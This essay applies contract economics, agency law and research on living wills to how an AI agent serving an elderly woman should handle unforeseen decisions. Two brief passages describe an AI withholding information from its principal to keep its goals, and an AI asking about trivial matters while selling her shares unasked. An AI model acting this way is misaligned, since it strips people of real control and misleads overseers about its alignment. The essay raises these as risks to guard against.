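In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Herbert Simon (1951) compared two ways of buying someone's work. Under a sales contract, both sides agree in advance on a specific task and a price. Under an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within limits. Simon worked out when each contract is better and how much authority a rational worker would give the employer.

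Suppose Ruth hires a home help for the mornings. Some days she needs shopping done and other days she needs company, and she can't tell which until she wakes up. The right task is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4. If both needs are equally common, fixing the task in advance gives her 7 on average, while choosing each morning gives her 10, so she can pay up to 3 more for the right to choose. The helper doesn't much mind which job she does, so she will probably accept less than 3 extra.

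Suppose the contract also lets Ruth send the helper up a ladder to clear the gutters. This is worth 11 to Ruth but costs the helper 9 in effort and fear, against 2 for the other tasks. A selfish employer would order it, gaining 1 while costing the helper 7 more, so the helper should insist that the contract exclude ladders. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt summarise Simon's argument as a trade-off between flexibility and employer moral hazard, the risk that an employer will misuse the freedom to choose tasks.

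With an AI agent, Ruth is the one who needs limits on what the agent can decide, because its choices affect her. Simon's reasoning still helps to set them. She can safely hand over choices that she is nearly indifferent to and that depend on facts nobody will know until the day. The carer's hours meet both conditions, but the sale of her house meets only the second, because she cares how it turns out.

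Ruth could instead approve each step as it comes up, but an agent that had to call her before every phone call would not be worth having. Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, models a similar arrangement, in which an entrepreneur and a worker bargain over each action and do nothing until they agree. He finds that employment's advantage over such bargaining is greater when the two have more to gain from staying together.

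### Who decides the missing things

The economist Oliver Hart shared a Nobel prize in 2016 for work on gaps in contracts. In his prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), he recalls that he and Sanford Grossman spent days in 1983 trying to explain why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it. They made progress when they accepted that contracts leave things out, and asked "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" They called this the residual control right, and in their theory the owner of an asset holds it over every use of the asset that no contract has settled.

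His main example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant signs a long contract for pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the contract doesn't list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The plant can offer to pay for cleaner coal, but it has no other mine nearby, so the mine can demand a high price. Economists call this hold-up. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, the plant's owner could have ordered cleaner coal. Buying the mine has a drawback too, because a mine manager who needs permission for every new idea has less reason to look for one.

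Ruth's care contract could leave a similar gap. Suppose it promises "a suitable carer every morning", and in the third year the carer she likes resigns. The company then sends a different stranger each day, which is cheaper and which the contract allows. By now its alarms are on her walls and its nurse manages her prescriptions, so moving to another company would take weeks. Her current company can therefore charge her a lot for one regular carer, which she might have got for very little before she signed. Leaving a matter open helps Ruth only if she will still be in a position to decide it later.

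The parties can agree on a way to revise their contract as they learn more. John Moore and Oliver Hart found in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) that this partly makes up for the gaps, but achieves less because the parties can also rescind the original contract. Ruth can change her own agent's instructions at any time, but not the terms she has agreed with a care company or a lender.

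Oliver Hart's early models also assume that both sides can see what the contract left out once the case arises, but Ruth may not be able to. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the economics of contracts to AI systems. They use Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the capacity to make it happen. Ruth has formal authority over her friends' offer, but if the agent reads all their letters and tells her only that a room has come up and the stairs are steep, the agent has in effect decided. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a powerful system that expects people to revise its goals might withhold information to keep the goals it has. Leaving a decision until the case arises therefore works only if the agent gives Ruth the facts then.

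### What an open option is worth

Postponing a decision often does some harm, so an agent needs some idea of what the delay is worth. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), the economist David Kreps modeled this without a list of future events. In his model, a person first chooses a set of options and later picks one of them. If she already knew what she would want, a set would be as good as the best option in it. Kreps allowed a set of two options to be better than either option alone. Ruth may say today that she would rather stay than move, and still prefer a contract that lets her do either.

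Kreps assumed that a larger set is never worse than a smaller one inside it, and that an option which adds nothing to a short list also adds nothing to a longer one. He proved that a person whose choices fit these assumptions acts as if she valued a set X at

$$V(X)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in X}u(x,s).$$

Each s is a way her tastes or circumstances might turn out, and u(x, s) is what option x would then be worth to her. In each case she takes the best option in the set, so adding options never makes a set worse for her. An economist would infer the list of cases from the sets she prefers, so nobody has to supply it, and she might be unable to describe any of them. Kreps returned to the idea in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992), and Nehring (1999) also treats a preference for keeping options open as a possible sign that people expect surprises they cannot foresee.

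Suppose plan A is a ten-year care contract in Ruth's own house. It is worth 6 if life goes on as expected and 0 if some surprise makes it useless. For a price of 1, the agent can keep plan B open, perhaps through a clause that lets her leave the contract early. In the event of a surprise, plan B is worth 5. If p is the chance of a surprise, then

$$\text{Commit to A}=6(1-p),\qquad \text{Keep B open}=6(1-p)+5p-1.$$

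Keeping B open is better when 5p is greater than 1, or p is above 0.2. Neither Ruth nor the agent has to say what the surprise will be. She can estimate its chance by counting how often in the last twenty years something unexpected overturned her plans. If it happened three or four times, the chance of another in the next ten years is well above 0.2.

The 5 is harder to justify, because it depends on plan B suiting a surprise that nobody can describe. If the clause would help with only half of the possible surprises, plan B is worth 2.5 on average, and the chance of a surprise has to exceed 0.4. An agent that can't foresee what will go wrong should therefore prefer general reserves such as savings and spare time, which help with many kinds of trouble, to elaborate preparations for particular events, such as a stairlift.

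Kreps also leaves out people who find choice unpleasant. If the early exit keeps Ruth awake wondering whether to leave, it has a drawback besides its price. She might sleep better with fewer options, even if she would have used one of those she no longer has.

### Open terms can cause resentment

Oliver Hart and John Moore argued in later work that leaving terms open can also damage a relationship. They assumed that people regard contract terms as fair if they agreed on them in a competitive market, but may resent choices the other side makes afterwards. Someone who feels short-changed then does the job less well while staying within the contract, which Hart and Moore call shading.

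In Oliver Hart's illustration, a buyer values an item at 20. It usually costs the seller 10 to make, but sometimes 16. A rigid contract fixes the price at 10, so there is no sale when the cost is 16. A flexible contract lets the buyer name any price from 10 to 16 once both sides know the cost. When the cost is 10, he pays 10, and the seller resents not getting the other 6. Suppose she lowers the quality of her work by half that amount, which reduces his gain from 10 to 7. When the cost is 16, he pays 16 and gains 4. If the high cost has a 20 per cent chance, the flexible contract gives him an expected gain of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4, while the rigid one gives him 0.8 × 10 = 8. He should choose flexibility only if the chance of a high cost is above three in seven.

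Oliver Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested this with students as buyers and sellers. Many buyers chose the rigid contract and earned more from it. If sellers had been purely selfish, they would never have shaded, because shading cost them a little too, and buyers would always have chosen the flexible contract. In a later version, buyers could send a message before the contract began, explaining how they would set the price in each case. Flexible contracts then worked better, though some of the disadvantage remained. If Ruth wants to change her carer's hours from week to week, she should tell the carer beforehand how she will decide.

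Oliver Hart describes his project as only a partial success, and says economists still have no widely accepted theory of incomplete contracts. He knows of no real contract that uses the scheme Maskin and Tirole proposed for rewarding honest reports of value. He concludes that people are not fully rational about contracts, which makes their behaviour harder to model.

### What to ask at the start

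If some cases can wait, the agent's first conversation with Ruth should be about how to handle them when they arise. The two should agree on how much the agent may spend without asking, which steps it must never take alone, and whom it should consult if she is ill. Ruth has dealt with builders, banks and doctors for fifty years, so she can probably answer these questions better than one about life in a shared house. She has less experience of delegating to software, and may want to revise her answers after a month.

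*Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (2004), by Oliver Hart and John Moore, models a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties rule out everything else now and bargain later over what is on the list. A longer list gives them more freedom but less protection to anyone who has invested in the relationship. Ruth would also be setting her limits in advance, and she could get them wrong. "Never a care home" might bind her after a stroke to something she no longer wants. "Never a care home unless I have agreed to it that week" protects her from the agent and still lets her choose.

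The agent should also ask Ruth which mistakes she would want undone and which she could accept. It can check for itself whether a contract has an exit clause, but only Ruth can say whether giving away her late mother's piano would be a permanent loss or a relief.

It is harder to agree on when the agent should come back to her, since a list of events would have the same gaps as any other list. Contract law suggests another approach. Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite (2006), in *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, point out that people who could not have described an event beforehand may still recognise, once it happens, that it differs greatly from what they had in mind. A court can then release them from the contract. In one case they discuss, a company called Spalding had bought the right to cut timber on federal land, and the government cancelled the contract after a nearby fire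 required unforeseen remedial work. The court allowed the cancellation, asking whether the parties had actually considered such an event, not whether they should have.

Ruth could give her agent a similar instruction: "Come back to me if things are no longer what I had in mind when I told you." Following it requires judgement, but it would cover her friends' invitation without mentioning friends. Anderlini and colleagues also show why the agent shouldn't use it too readily. A court that often cancels contracts protects people from bad luck, but gives them less reason to invest in a relationship that may not last. Their ideal court steps in only when the unforeseen risk is large. If the agent reopened Ruth's care contract whenever bus fares rose, a carer would have little reason to learn how she likes things done.

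The law of agency applies the same idea to a principal's instructions. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has authority to act if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to. The agent must base this belief on what the principal has conveyed, interpreting her words and aims reasonably in light of what it knows by then. Suppose Ruth tells her agent in March to renew the care contract in June. In May, the agent learns that the company has stopped checking its carers' references. Ruth hasn't withdrawn the instruction, but the agent can no longer reasonably believe that she wants it carried out. It should tell her what it has learned and ask again. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI agent can follow the rule as a model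 but has no legal duty of its own to do so.

### When AI agents stop to ask

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer a choice between approaches it had worked out, which fits this view's recommendation to ask once there are concrete options to show. Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 per cent were to get approval before acting.

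People also changed how they supervised it. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to intervening when something came up. Intervening late is easier with software than with a house, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version.

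Other evidence suggests that models are poor at noticing when they need to ask. In 2025 Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and co-authors removed details from real software problems and gave them to AI agents. The agents had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, and rarely asked questions unless the researchers encouraged them to. When they did ask, their success rose by up to 74 per cent compared with when they worked alone. As in most such tests, the missing details already existed, and a simulated user could supply them.

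The number of questions an AI system asks can also be misleading. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a system's willingness to seek human input could show that its goals match ours, since a well-matched system should lose less when humans intervene. But they note that a system could ask often about matters where it already agrees with people or where little is at stake, and not ask about the rest. For example, Ruth's agent could ask her about tea every afternoon and still sell her shares without asking.

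Neither the Anthropic study nor the experiment by Vijayvargiya and his co-authors measured how much would have been lost by asking the same question later. That loss depends on how likely the answer is to make the work useless and how much work has already been done. As a rough example, suppose the agent is having Ruth's ground floor adapted, and there is a 30 per cent chance that her answer to some question will make the work useless. If the agent asks after four weeks, the average loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 weeks of work.

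If the agent wants to know what the principal meant by "home", she can answer as well today as in four weeks, so waiting loses 1.2 and gains nothing. If it wants to know whether she would live with her friends, her answer today might match her considered will 70% of the time, and her answer after seeing the house 95% of the time. With 10 at stake, the later answer is worth 9.5 − 7 = 2.5 more, which outweighs the loss from waiting four weeks and would still outweigh the loss from waiting up to eight. An agent should therefore ask at once about anything the principal already knows, and can wait when seeing the real case will improve her answer.

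### When nobody can answer in time

This view depends on Ruth being available when the case arises, but she could be unconscious in hospital when a pipe bursts. *Complexity and Contract* gives the example of firefighters, who have to respond to unexpected events in a burning building and have no time to renegotiate their duties.

American agency law has long allowed for this. The *Restatement of the Law Second, Agency* (1958) addresses unforeseen situations that the principal's instructions don't cover. If the agent can't practicably reach the principal, it may do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its care. Ruth's agent can therefore call a plumber. It could not sell the house to take advantage of a rise in the market, because a missed profit doesn't usually count as a loss under this rule.

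The friends' invitation is less urgent, but they need an answer by Friday. If £500 will hold the room for two months, the agent should probably pay, provided Ruth has allowed it to spend that much. The agent should look for a step like this, which leaves the choice to Ruth, before it works out which house is better for her.

Sometimes no such step exists. Suppose the friends can't hold the room, and the only way to pay for it is to accept an offer on Ruth's house that also expires on Friday. Letting the offer expire would lose the room, so doing nothing is also a final choice. The agent can compare how hard each loss would be to repair. Ruth might find another room, though perhaps not with these friends, and she is very unlikely to get her house back. That is a reason to refuse the offer, but the agent can't learn from it which life she would have preferred.

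### Walking round the vase

For gaps like these, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look to shared norms. They take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The robot's reward doesn't account for vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract paid only for boxes would walk round it. She knows people would blame her for the damage, might make her pay, and might not hire her again. Lawyers would say her contract includes an implied term against breaking things.

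Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human values will need support of this kind from outside its instructions. They think programming in a list of norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract, so an AI system would have to learn to predict what a particular community would condemn. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, the worker should perhaps break the vase, but not if the patients hold it sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that recommends an evening in a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol.

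Norms settle a lot of what Ruth left unsaid. Her agent should keep her diary private and make sure her cat is fed while she is in hospital, without being told or needing to ask. Putting such norms in a written agreement can also strengthen them. In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, David Frydlinger and Oliver Hart (2024) propose that companies write principles such as fairness and integrity into their contracts to guide them in cases the contracts don't cover. Most people are already inclined to follow these norms, and Frydlinger and Hart think stating them would reinforce that inclination.

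### What most people want

Contract law also fills gaps with default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner examined how courts and legislatures should choose these rules. The usual answer was to choose the rule most parties would have wanted, which saves them the trouble of writing it down. For example, if a contract for the sale of goods leaves out the price, an American court will generally supply a reasonable one.

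Ayres and Gertner argued that some defaults, which they called penalty defaults, should instead be unwelcome to at least one side, so that it has a reason to speak up. Their best-known example is the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the miller sued for the profits he lost while the mill stood idle. The court rejected his claim to those profits because the carrier could not have foreseen the loss. Under this rule, a miller who stands to lose a lot from a delay has to say so beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. Eric Posner argued in 2006 that American contract law contains no true penalty defaults, because the supposed examples have other explanations. Ruth could use the idea even if he is right about the law.

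A penalty default works only on someone who has the information and is withholding it. The miller knew that his mill had stopped, but Ruth had never thought of living with her friends, so a rule that punished her for not mentioning them would achieve nothing. She should aim the penalty at whoever knows more, usually the agent or the company behind it. For example, she could agree with the company that no care contract lasting over a year will bind her unless the agent has told her in writing about its commission and the alternatives it considered. The company would then have to make sure she is told if it wants the contract to hold.

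Defaults that copy the majority have a different weakness, because they follow the typical person's wishes rather than Ruth's. Suppose 80 per cent of people in their seventies who have had a fall would want a carer in the house at night. An agent that knew nothing else about Ruth should guess that she would too, but she may be one of the other 20 per cent. Giving everyone what the majority wants can even do more harm than good overall. If a carer benefits each person who wants one by 2 units and harms each of the others by 10 through lost privacy and sleep, the average effect of giving everyone a carer is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4.

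Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe norms as patterns in a group that cannot be reduced to anyone's preferences, and treat learning norms as a separate research task from learning preferences. They don't claim that norms reveal what an individual wants. The norm of walking round the vase shows what other people will accept, whatever the owner thinks of it. Norms therefore suit decisions that affect Ruth's neighbours and carers, but they give the agent no authority over how she spends her nights.

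Ayres and Gertner also discuss tailored defaults, which try to supply what the particular parties would have agreed to. For Ruth, that would mean going back to the difficult task of predicting her answer. Under the simpler rule in the *Restatement* of 2006, an agent follows what it knows its principal means by her instructions, and falls back on what a reasonable person would understand only if it does not know. So if the agent knows that Ruth has always said "company" to mean her cat, it should not treat the word as a request for a lodger.

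While Ruth is in hospital, norms are most useful to the agent for steps that she can later reverse or easily afford. Most people in her place would want someone to thank the friends, explain what has happened and offer the £500 deposit. If Ruth wakes up and says she would never have considered the room, she will have lost the deposit but will still have her house.

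## Whether answers given in advance match what people later want

Before she went into hospital, Ruth could have written a living will, a document stating which treatments she would accept if she could no longer speak for herself. American hospitals have been legally required to tell patients about living wills since the early 1990s. Researchers have spent decades comparing what people say in advance with what they say later, in the longest-running test of asking people about situations they have not faced.

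Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, set out five conditions for living wills to work as a general policy:

1. People have to make them.
2. They have to decide what treatment they would want if they could no longer choose.
3. They have to state that decision clearly and accurately.
4. The document has to reach the people who are deciding for them.
5. Those people have to understand it and follow it.

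Fagerlin and Schneider conclude that American practice met none of these conditions and was unlikely ever to do so. Only about 18 per cent of people had a living will. Researchers checked the hospital records of 182 patients who had made one and found the form in 16 per cent of the records. When Schneider asked people what their own living wills said, they usually answered only, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

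An AI agent could fix much of this, because it would not lose the form and could take its time over the questions. In one study of doctors discussing living wills with their patients, half the conversations lasted less than 5.6 minutes, and the patient typically spoke for 1.7 minutes. The second condition is harder to meet, because Ruth may not know what she will want even if the agent keeps perfect records and gives her a whole evening to think.

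### How often people change their answers

Fagerlin and Schneider cite a pooled analysis of eleven studies in which almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed, over periods as short as two years. The share that stayed the same averaged 71 per cent and ranged from 57 to 89 per cent between studies. The analysis was unpublished when they cited it, so the average is only a rough guide.

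Other researchers followed 189 people aged 60 or over who had advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. They interviewed them at least every four months for up to two years, and asked whether they would accept a very burdensome treatment for a chance of avoiding death. Over the interviews, 35 per cent became more willing and then less, or the reverse. When asked about risking physical disability to avoid death, 48 per cent wavered in this way, and 49 per cent did when asked about cognitive disability. People whose health varied were more likely to waver, but many whose health was steady also did.

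Wavering is harder to plan for than a lasting change of mind. If Ruth gradually lost interest in treatment as an illness advanced, her agent could update her living will, but if her answers went back and forth, the latest version might be out of date within months.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 more recent studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their answers. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview.

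Part of that increase may arise because the review counts anyone who changed at least once. Suppose every patient had a fixed view but gave the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, through tiredness or a misheard question. About 10 per cent would seem to have changed their minds after two interviews, and about 30 per cent after seven. The highest figures for instability therefore probably overstate how often people really change their minds.

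Some studies have found much steadier answers. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86 per cent of 85 older people in Spain had the same preferences after 18 months. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that 12 per cent of 5,646 older Americans changed their preferences at some point in eight years. But it measured preferences by whether people reported having asked in a living will to limit treatment, and people can change their minds without changing the document. Fagerlin and Schneider cite evidence that people often don't notice that their views have changed, which makes them less likely to revise what they wrote.

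The Spanish participants came from primary care centres, while the patients in Murali and colleagues' review were seriously ill. Ruth's answers may likewise stay the same for years while her life is stable, then change when her life does, which is when her agent would need them. Asking her again at that point doesn't always solve the problem. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider describe, people wanted less life-sustaining treatment after a hospital stay, but three to six months later their wishes had almost returned to what they had been before. If an agent replaced Ruth's old answers with those she gave in hospital, it might have to change them back within months.

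These results weaken the case for having an agent foresee cases and ask about them, at least when the answers have to last. They weaken it less when the agent is asking about something Ruth will decide next week.

### Whether broad aims last longer

An agent could try to avoid the problem by asking about aims instead of treatments, as Maskin and Tirole's theorem suggests for contracts. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for six months after an acute illness and asked how important six aims were to them. Most participants consistently rated five of the aims as important, including comfort, independence and staying out of hospital. Only 32 to 43 per cent rated the sixth, extending life, as important.

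Ratings like these can be steady because they don't require anyone to give anything up, so they leave open the trade-offs that Ruth has never made. Fagerlin and Schneider similarly think that the "values history", a long questionnaire on a patient's general beliefs, produces platitudes that don't settle particular cases. Murali and colleagues found no difference between how often patients changed their broad goals and how often they changed their minds about specific treatments. Asking about aims is still useful for ruling things out, but there is little evidence that it makes decisions last longer.

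### The same treatment in different words

Some answers change within a single sitting. Fagerlin and Schneider report an experiment in which 201 older people considered the same medical intervention described in different ways. They accepted it 12 per cent of the time when the description was negative, 18 per cent when it used the wording of a living will already in use, and 30 per cent when it was positive. Of the participants, 77 per cent changed their minds at least once when only the description had changed.

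Neither illness nor the passage of time can explain these changes. They fit the theory that people often construct their preferences as they answer. They also support Velleman's doubt that there is a neutral way to present the facts. That doubt is a problem for an agent that tries to predict what Ruth would have said.

The agent could therefore describe the night carer to Ruth twice, preferably on different days, once by what Ruth would gain and once by what she would lose, and see whether her answer stays the same. This takes twice as long, so it makes sense when the question is whether to sell her house, but not when it is what time she has tea.

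### Questions that change the later choice

Asking people what they will do can also change what they do. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked, and 48 per cent said they would. When the request came, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed to help, compared with 4 per cent of people who had not. The predictions greatly overstated how many people would have agreed without first making a prediction, but they came partly true because making them led more people to agree.

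Vicki Morwitz and co-authors found in 1993 that asking households whether they intended to buy a car raised the share who bought one by about a third. Most effects are more modest. In 2016 Chantelle Wood and co-authors pooled 116 published tests and found a small average effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In 2015 Angela Rodrigues and co-authors found an even smaller effect in trials on health behaviour, along with signs that journals were more likely to publish positive results. Such questions have changed behaviour in many settings, but we shouldn't expect them to influence most people as strongly as they influenced Sherman's volunteers.

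Stable answers don't always show foresight, because giving an answer can influence a later choice. Suppose Ruth's agent asks in March whether she would live with friends, and she says yes to be agreeable. In June her friends invite her, and she accepts partly because she remembers saying she would. Her answer matches her choice, but she didn't foresee what she would want. Studies that interview the same people repeatedly could overstate foresight in the same way.

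Suggestions from AI systems can have a similar influence. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and co-authors asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side when completing sentences. Those participants argued for that side more often, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had also moved towards it.

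Sterling Williams-Ceci and co-authors, several of whom had worked on the first experiment, then ran a similar test on other public issues with 2,582 people. The assistant's suggestions again shifted people's attitudes, more than reading similar arguments did. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

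These were short tasks on political and social questions, and a person may hold firmer views about her own home. Still, they show a risk for an agent that helps Ruth form her wishes by giving her a draft to react to. If it drafts a warm reply to her friends, she may come to feel more warmly about the room. The agent could tell her how it may have influenced her, but the experiments on warnings suggest that this may not undo the effect. This is a reason to predict her wishes without asking, or to wait until she has seen the house.

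### When the later answer is better

People sometimes change their answers because they have learned something. *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994) describes interviews with 287 older patients at a practice in Denver. At first, 41 per cent said they would want doctors to try to restart their heart after a cardiac arrest. After they heard how few patients survive to leave hospital, only 22 per cent did. A study that measured only whether answers stayed the same would count this change as inconsistency, although the second answers were better informed.

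What people want can also change because they recover. *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences* found that most patients with mild or moderate depression wanted much the same medical care before and after treatment for depression. But 11 patients, or 26 per cent, wanted more life-sustaining treatment after it. They had been more severely depressed and more hopeless at the start, and more likely to overestimate the risks of treatment. The study advises doctors to encourage such patients to put off writing a living will. Ruth's agent has a similar reason not to record lasting instructions from her in the week after a funeral.

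It isn't always clear which answer is better. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study of 18 women in a natural childbirth class. Before labour, their preferences about avoiding anaesthesia were fairly stable. During active labour they shifted towards avoiding pain, and after the birth they shifted back towards avoiding anaesthesia next time. During labour the women knew more about the pain than before, but they were also in pain while they answered. Afterwards they had the experience and some distance from it, but they no longer had to bear the result. Someone who believes that experience gives people their real preferences would have to choose between the preferences the women had during labour and those they had after the birth.

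The Denver result supports the view that people first need help to form an answer, because a few facts changed so many replies. The childbirth study only partly supports leaving a decision until the case arises. People who wait learn things that nobody knew beforehand, but they may have to decide in pain or in a hurry. If Ruth's agent waits until the friends have found a house, it should still try to give her a few quiet days after the visit.

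### Asking the people who know her

When a patient can't decide about treatment, a surrogate, often a husband, wife or child, usually has to judge what the patient would have chosen. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates do this. The studies put 151 imaginary situations to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one, patients imagined that they had had a major stroke, had been in a coma for months and would probably not wake up. They said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogates separately guessed the answer. Overall, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

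Surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy is well above the 50 per cent expected by chance on a question with two possible answers, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that they are no more reliable than chance. A harder test is whether they do better than a guess based on what most people want. Shalowitz and colleagues tried one such rule, using American opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the situations where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. These situations were easier than average, but knowing the patient for decades gave surrogates no advantage over the rule.

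Surrogates also tend to be overconfident. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 and over about their partners' wishes for the end of life. Over 80 per cent believed they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35 to 81 per cent depending on the question. Almost 95 per cent of the respondents wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover. A stranger who guessed that every partner wanted the same could have been right more often than the respondents were on any question.

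However, a rule that copies the majority gives the wrong answer for people whose wishes are unusual. A daughter might know that her mother is one of them, even if she is right less often than the rule overall.

### Whether talking beforehand helps

The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's wishes more accurately after discussing them with the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement in the studies they reviewed. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) list studies on both sides in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*. One study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs linked earlier discussion to about 29 per cent higher accuracy, and another of 300 pairs also found an advantage when the patient had talked about the subject in detail. Two analyses covering 2,750 pairs found that such conversations did not make surrogates more accurate. These comparisons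 can't isolate the effect of a conversation, because families who discuss death may already understand each other better.

A randomised trial avoids that difficulty. Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, studied 58 pairs of palliative care patients and caregivers in Portugal. Each patient filled in the official Portuguese living will, and the caregiver filled in another on the patient's behalf. Half the pairs then spent 40 to 50 minutes going through the patient's answers with a doctor. The other pairs spent as long discussing symptoms with the same doctor. A month later, the caregivers filled in the form again.

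Agreement rose on 8 of the 12 questions among pairs who had discussed the answers, and on 3 of the 12 among the others. On resuscitation, for example, it rose from 72 to 83 per cent in the first group and fell from 66 to 62 per cent in the second. None of the changes was statistically significant. With only 29 pairs in each group, the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit, so it leaves open whether discussion helps.

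Showing people a situation may work better than describing it. Clayton and colleagues include a study in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and others only heard a description. All those who saw the video predicted the patient's wishes correctly, compared with a third of the others. The study had only 14 pairs, so this is weak evidence at most, but it fits the view that people answer better when they have something concrete to react to.

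Nearly all these studies compare the surrogate's guess with what the patient says about an imaginary situation, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient what she wants now. The Portuguese trial compared the caregivers' second forms with patients' answers that were already a month old. If those answers can change, a surrogate may match them and still be wrong about what the patient wants when the decision has to be made.

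A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of error add up. Suppose a daughter has a 68 per cent chance of predicting her mother's present answer to a yes-or-no question, and that answer has a 71 per cent chance of staying the same. The prediction will match the later answer if both hold, or if the daughter is wrong and her mother then changes her mind. If the two errors are unrelated, the chance is

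$$0.68\times0.71+0.32\times0.29\approx0.58.$$

The true figure could be higher or lower, because the answers that are hardest to predict may also be the most likely to change. But if Ruth's daughter makes a prediction today and files it away, it could be little better than chance in two years.

### Predicting from a person's own records

If common preferences predict as well as relatives do, a computer that also uses facts about the individual might do better. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes further training a language model on one patient's own material. This could include emails, medical records, past treatment decisions, answers to questionnaires and choices in specially designed games. Designers could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more often.

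When the patient could no longer decide, doctors and relatives would ask the model which treatment she would probably want, how she would want the decision made, and how strong and certain those preferences were. Its answers would help the family decide. Critics object that predictors based on age, sex and similar facts treat a patient as a member of a group and ignore her own reasons. Earp and colleagues expect the model to answer that objection.

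Earp and colleagues knew of no such system that anyone had built or tested, but related systems have been tested outside medicine. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and co-authors interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model predict each person's survey answers. On a standard social survey, the model matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When people repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. The model's match rate was therefore about 85 per cent of the people's own.

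In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and co-authors ran a larger set of tests, with less encouraging results. They compared people with "digital twins", models that had each received detailed information about one person. Across 19 studies, the correlation between a twin's answers and its person's was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relation. A model that predicts a person's answers well on one survey may therefore do poorly on different questions. Neither project tested decisions about life-sustaining treatment.

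Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the predictor would add nothing useful even if it worked as designed. If Ruth's emails contain clear evidence of what she would want, her doctors can read the emails, which give more context than the model's answer. If the emails lack such evidence, the model will produce a plausible reply that at best reflects what similar people want. The objection is strongest when one or two messages settle the matter, and weaker when the evidence is small hints in forty years of letters, which no doctor has time to read. In that case the agent could find the relevant passages and show them to Ruth's daughter instead of only reporting a prediction.

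*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the further difficulty that such a model may capture what a person now thinks about a future illness but miss what she will think once she has it. More emails wouldn't solve this, because Ruth wrote them all before she was ill. The results so far give some support to the view that an agent should predict her wishes on ordinary matters of opinion, but very little for situations in which she can't be asked.

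### Naming a person

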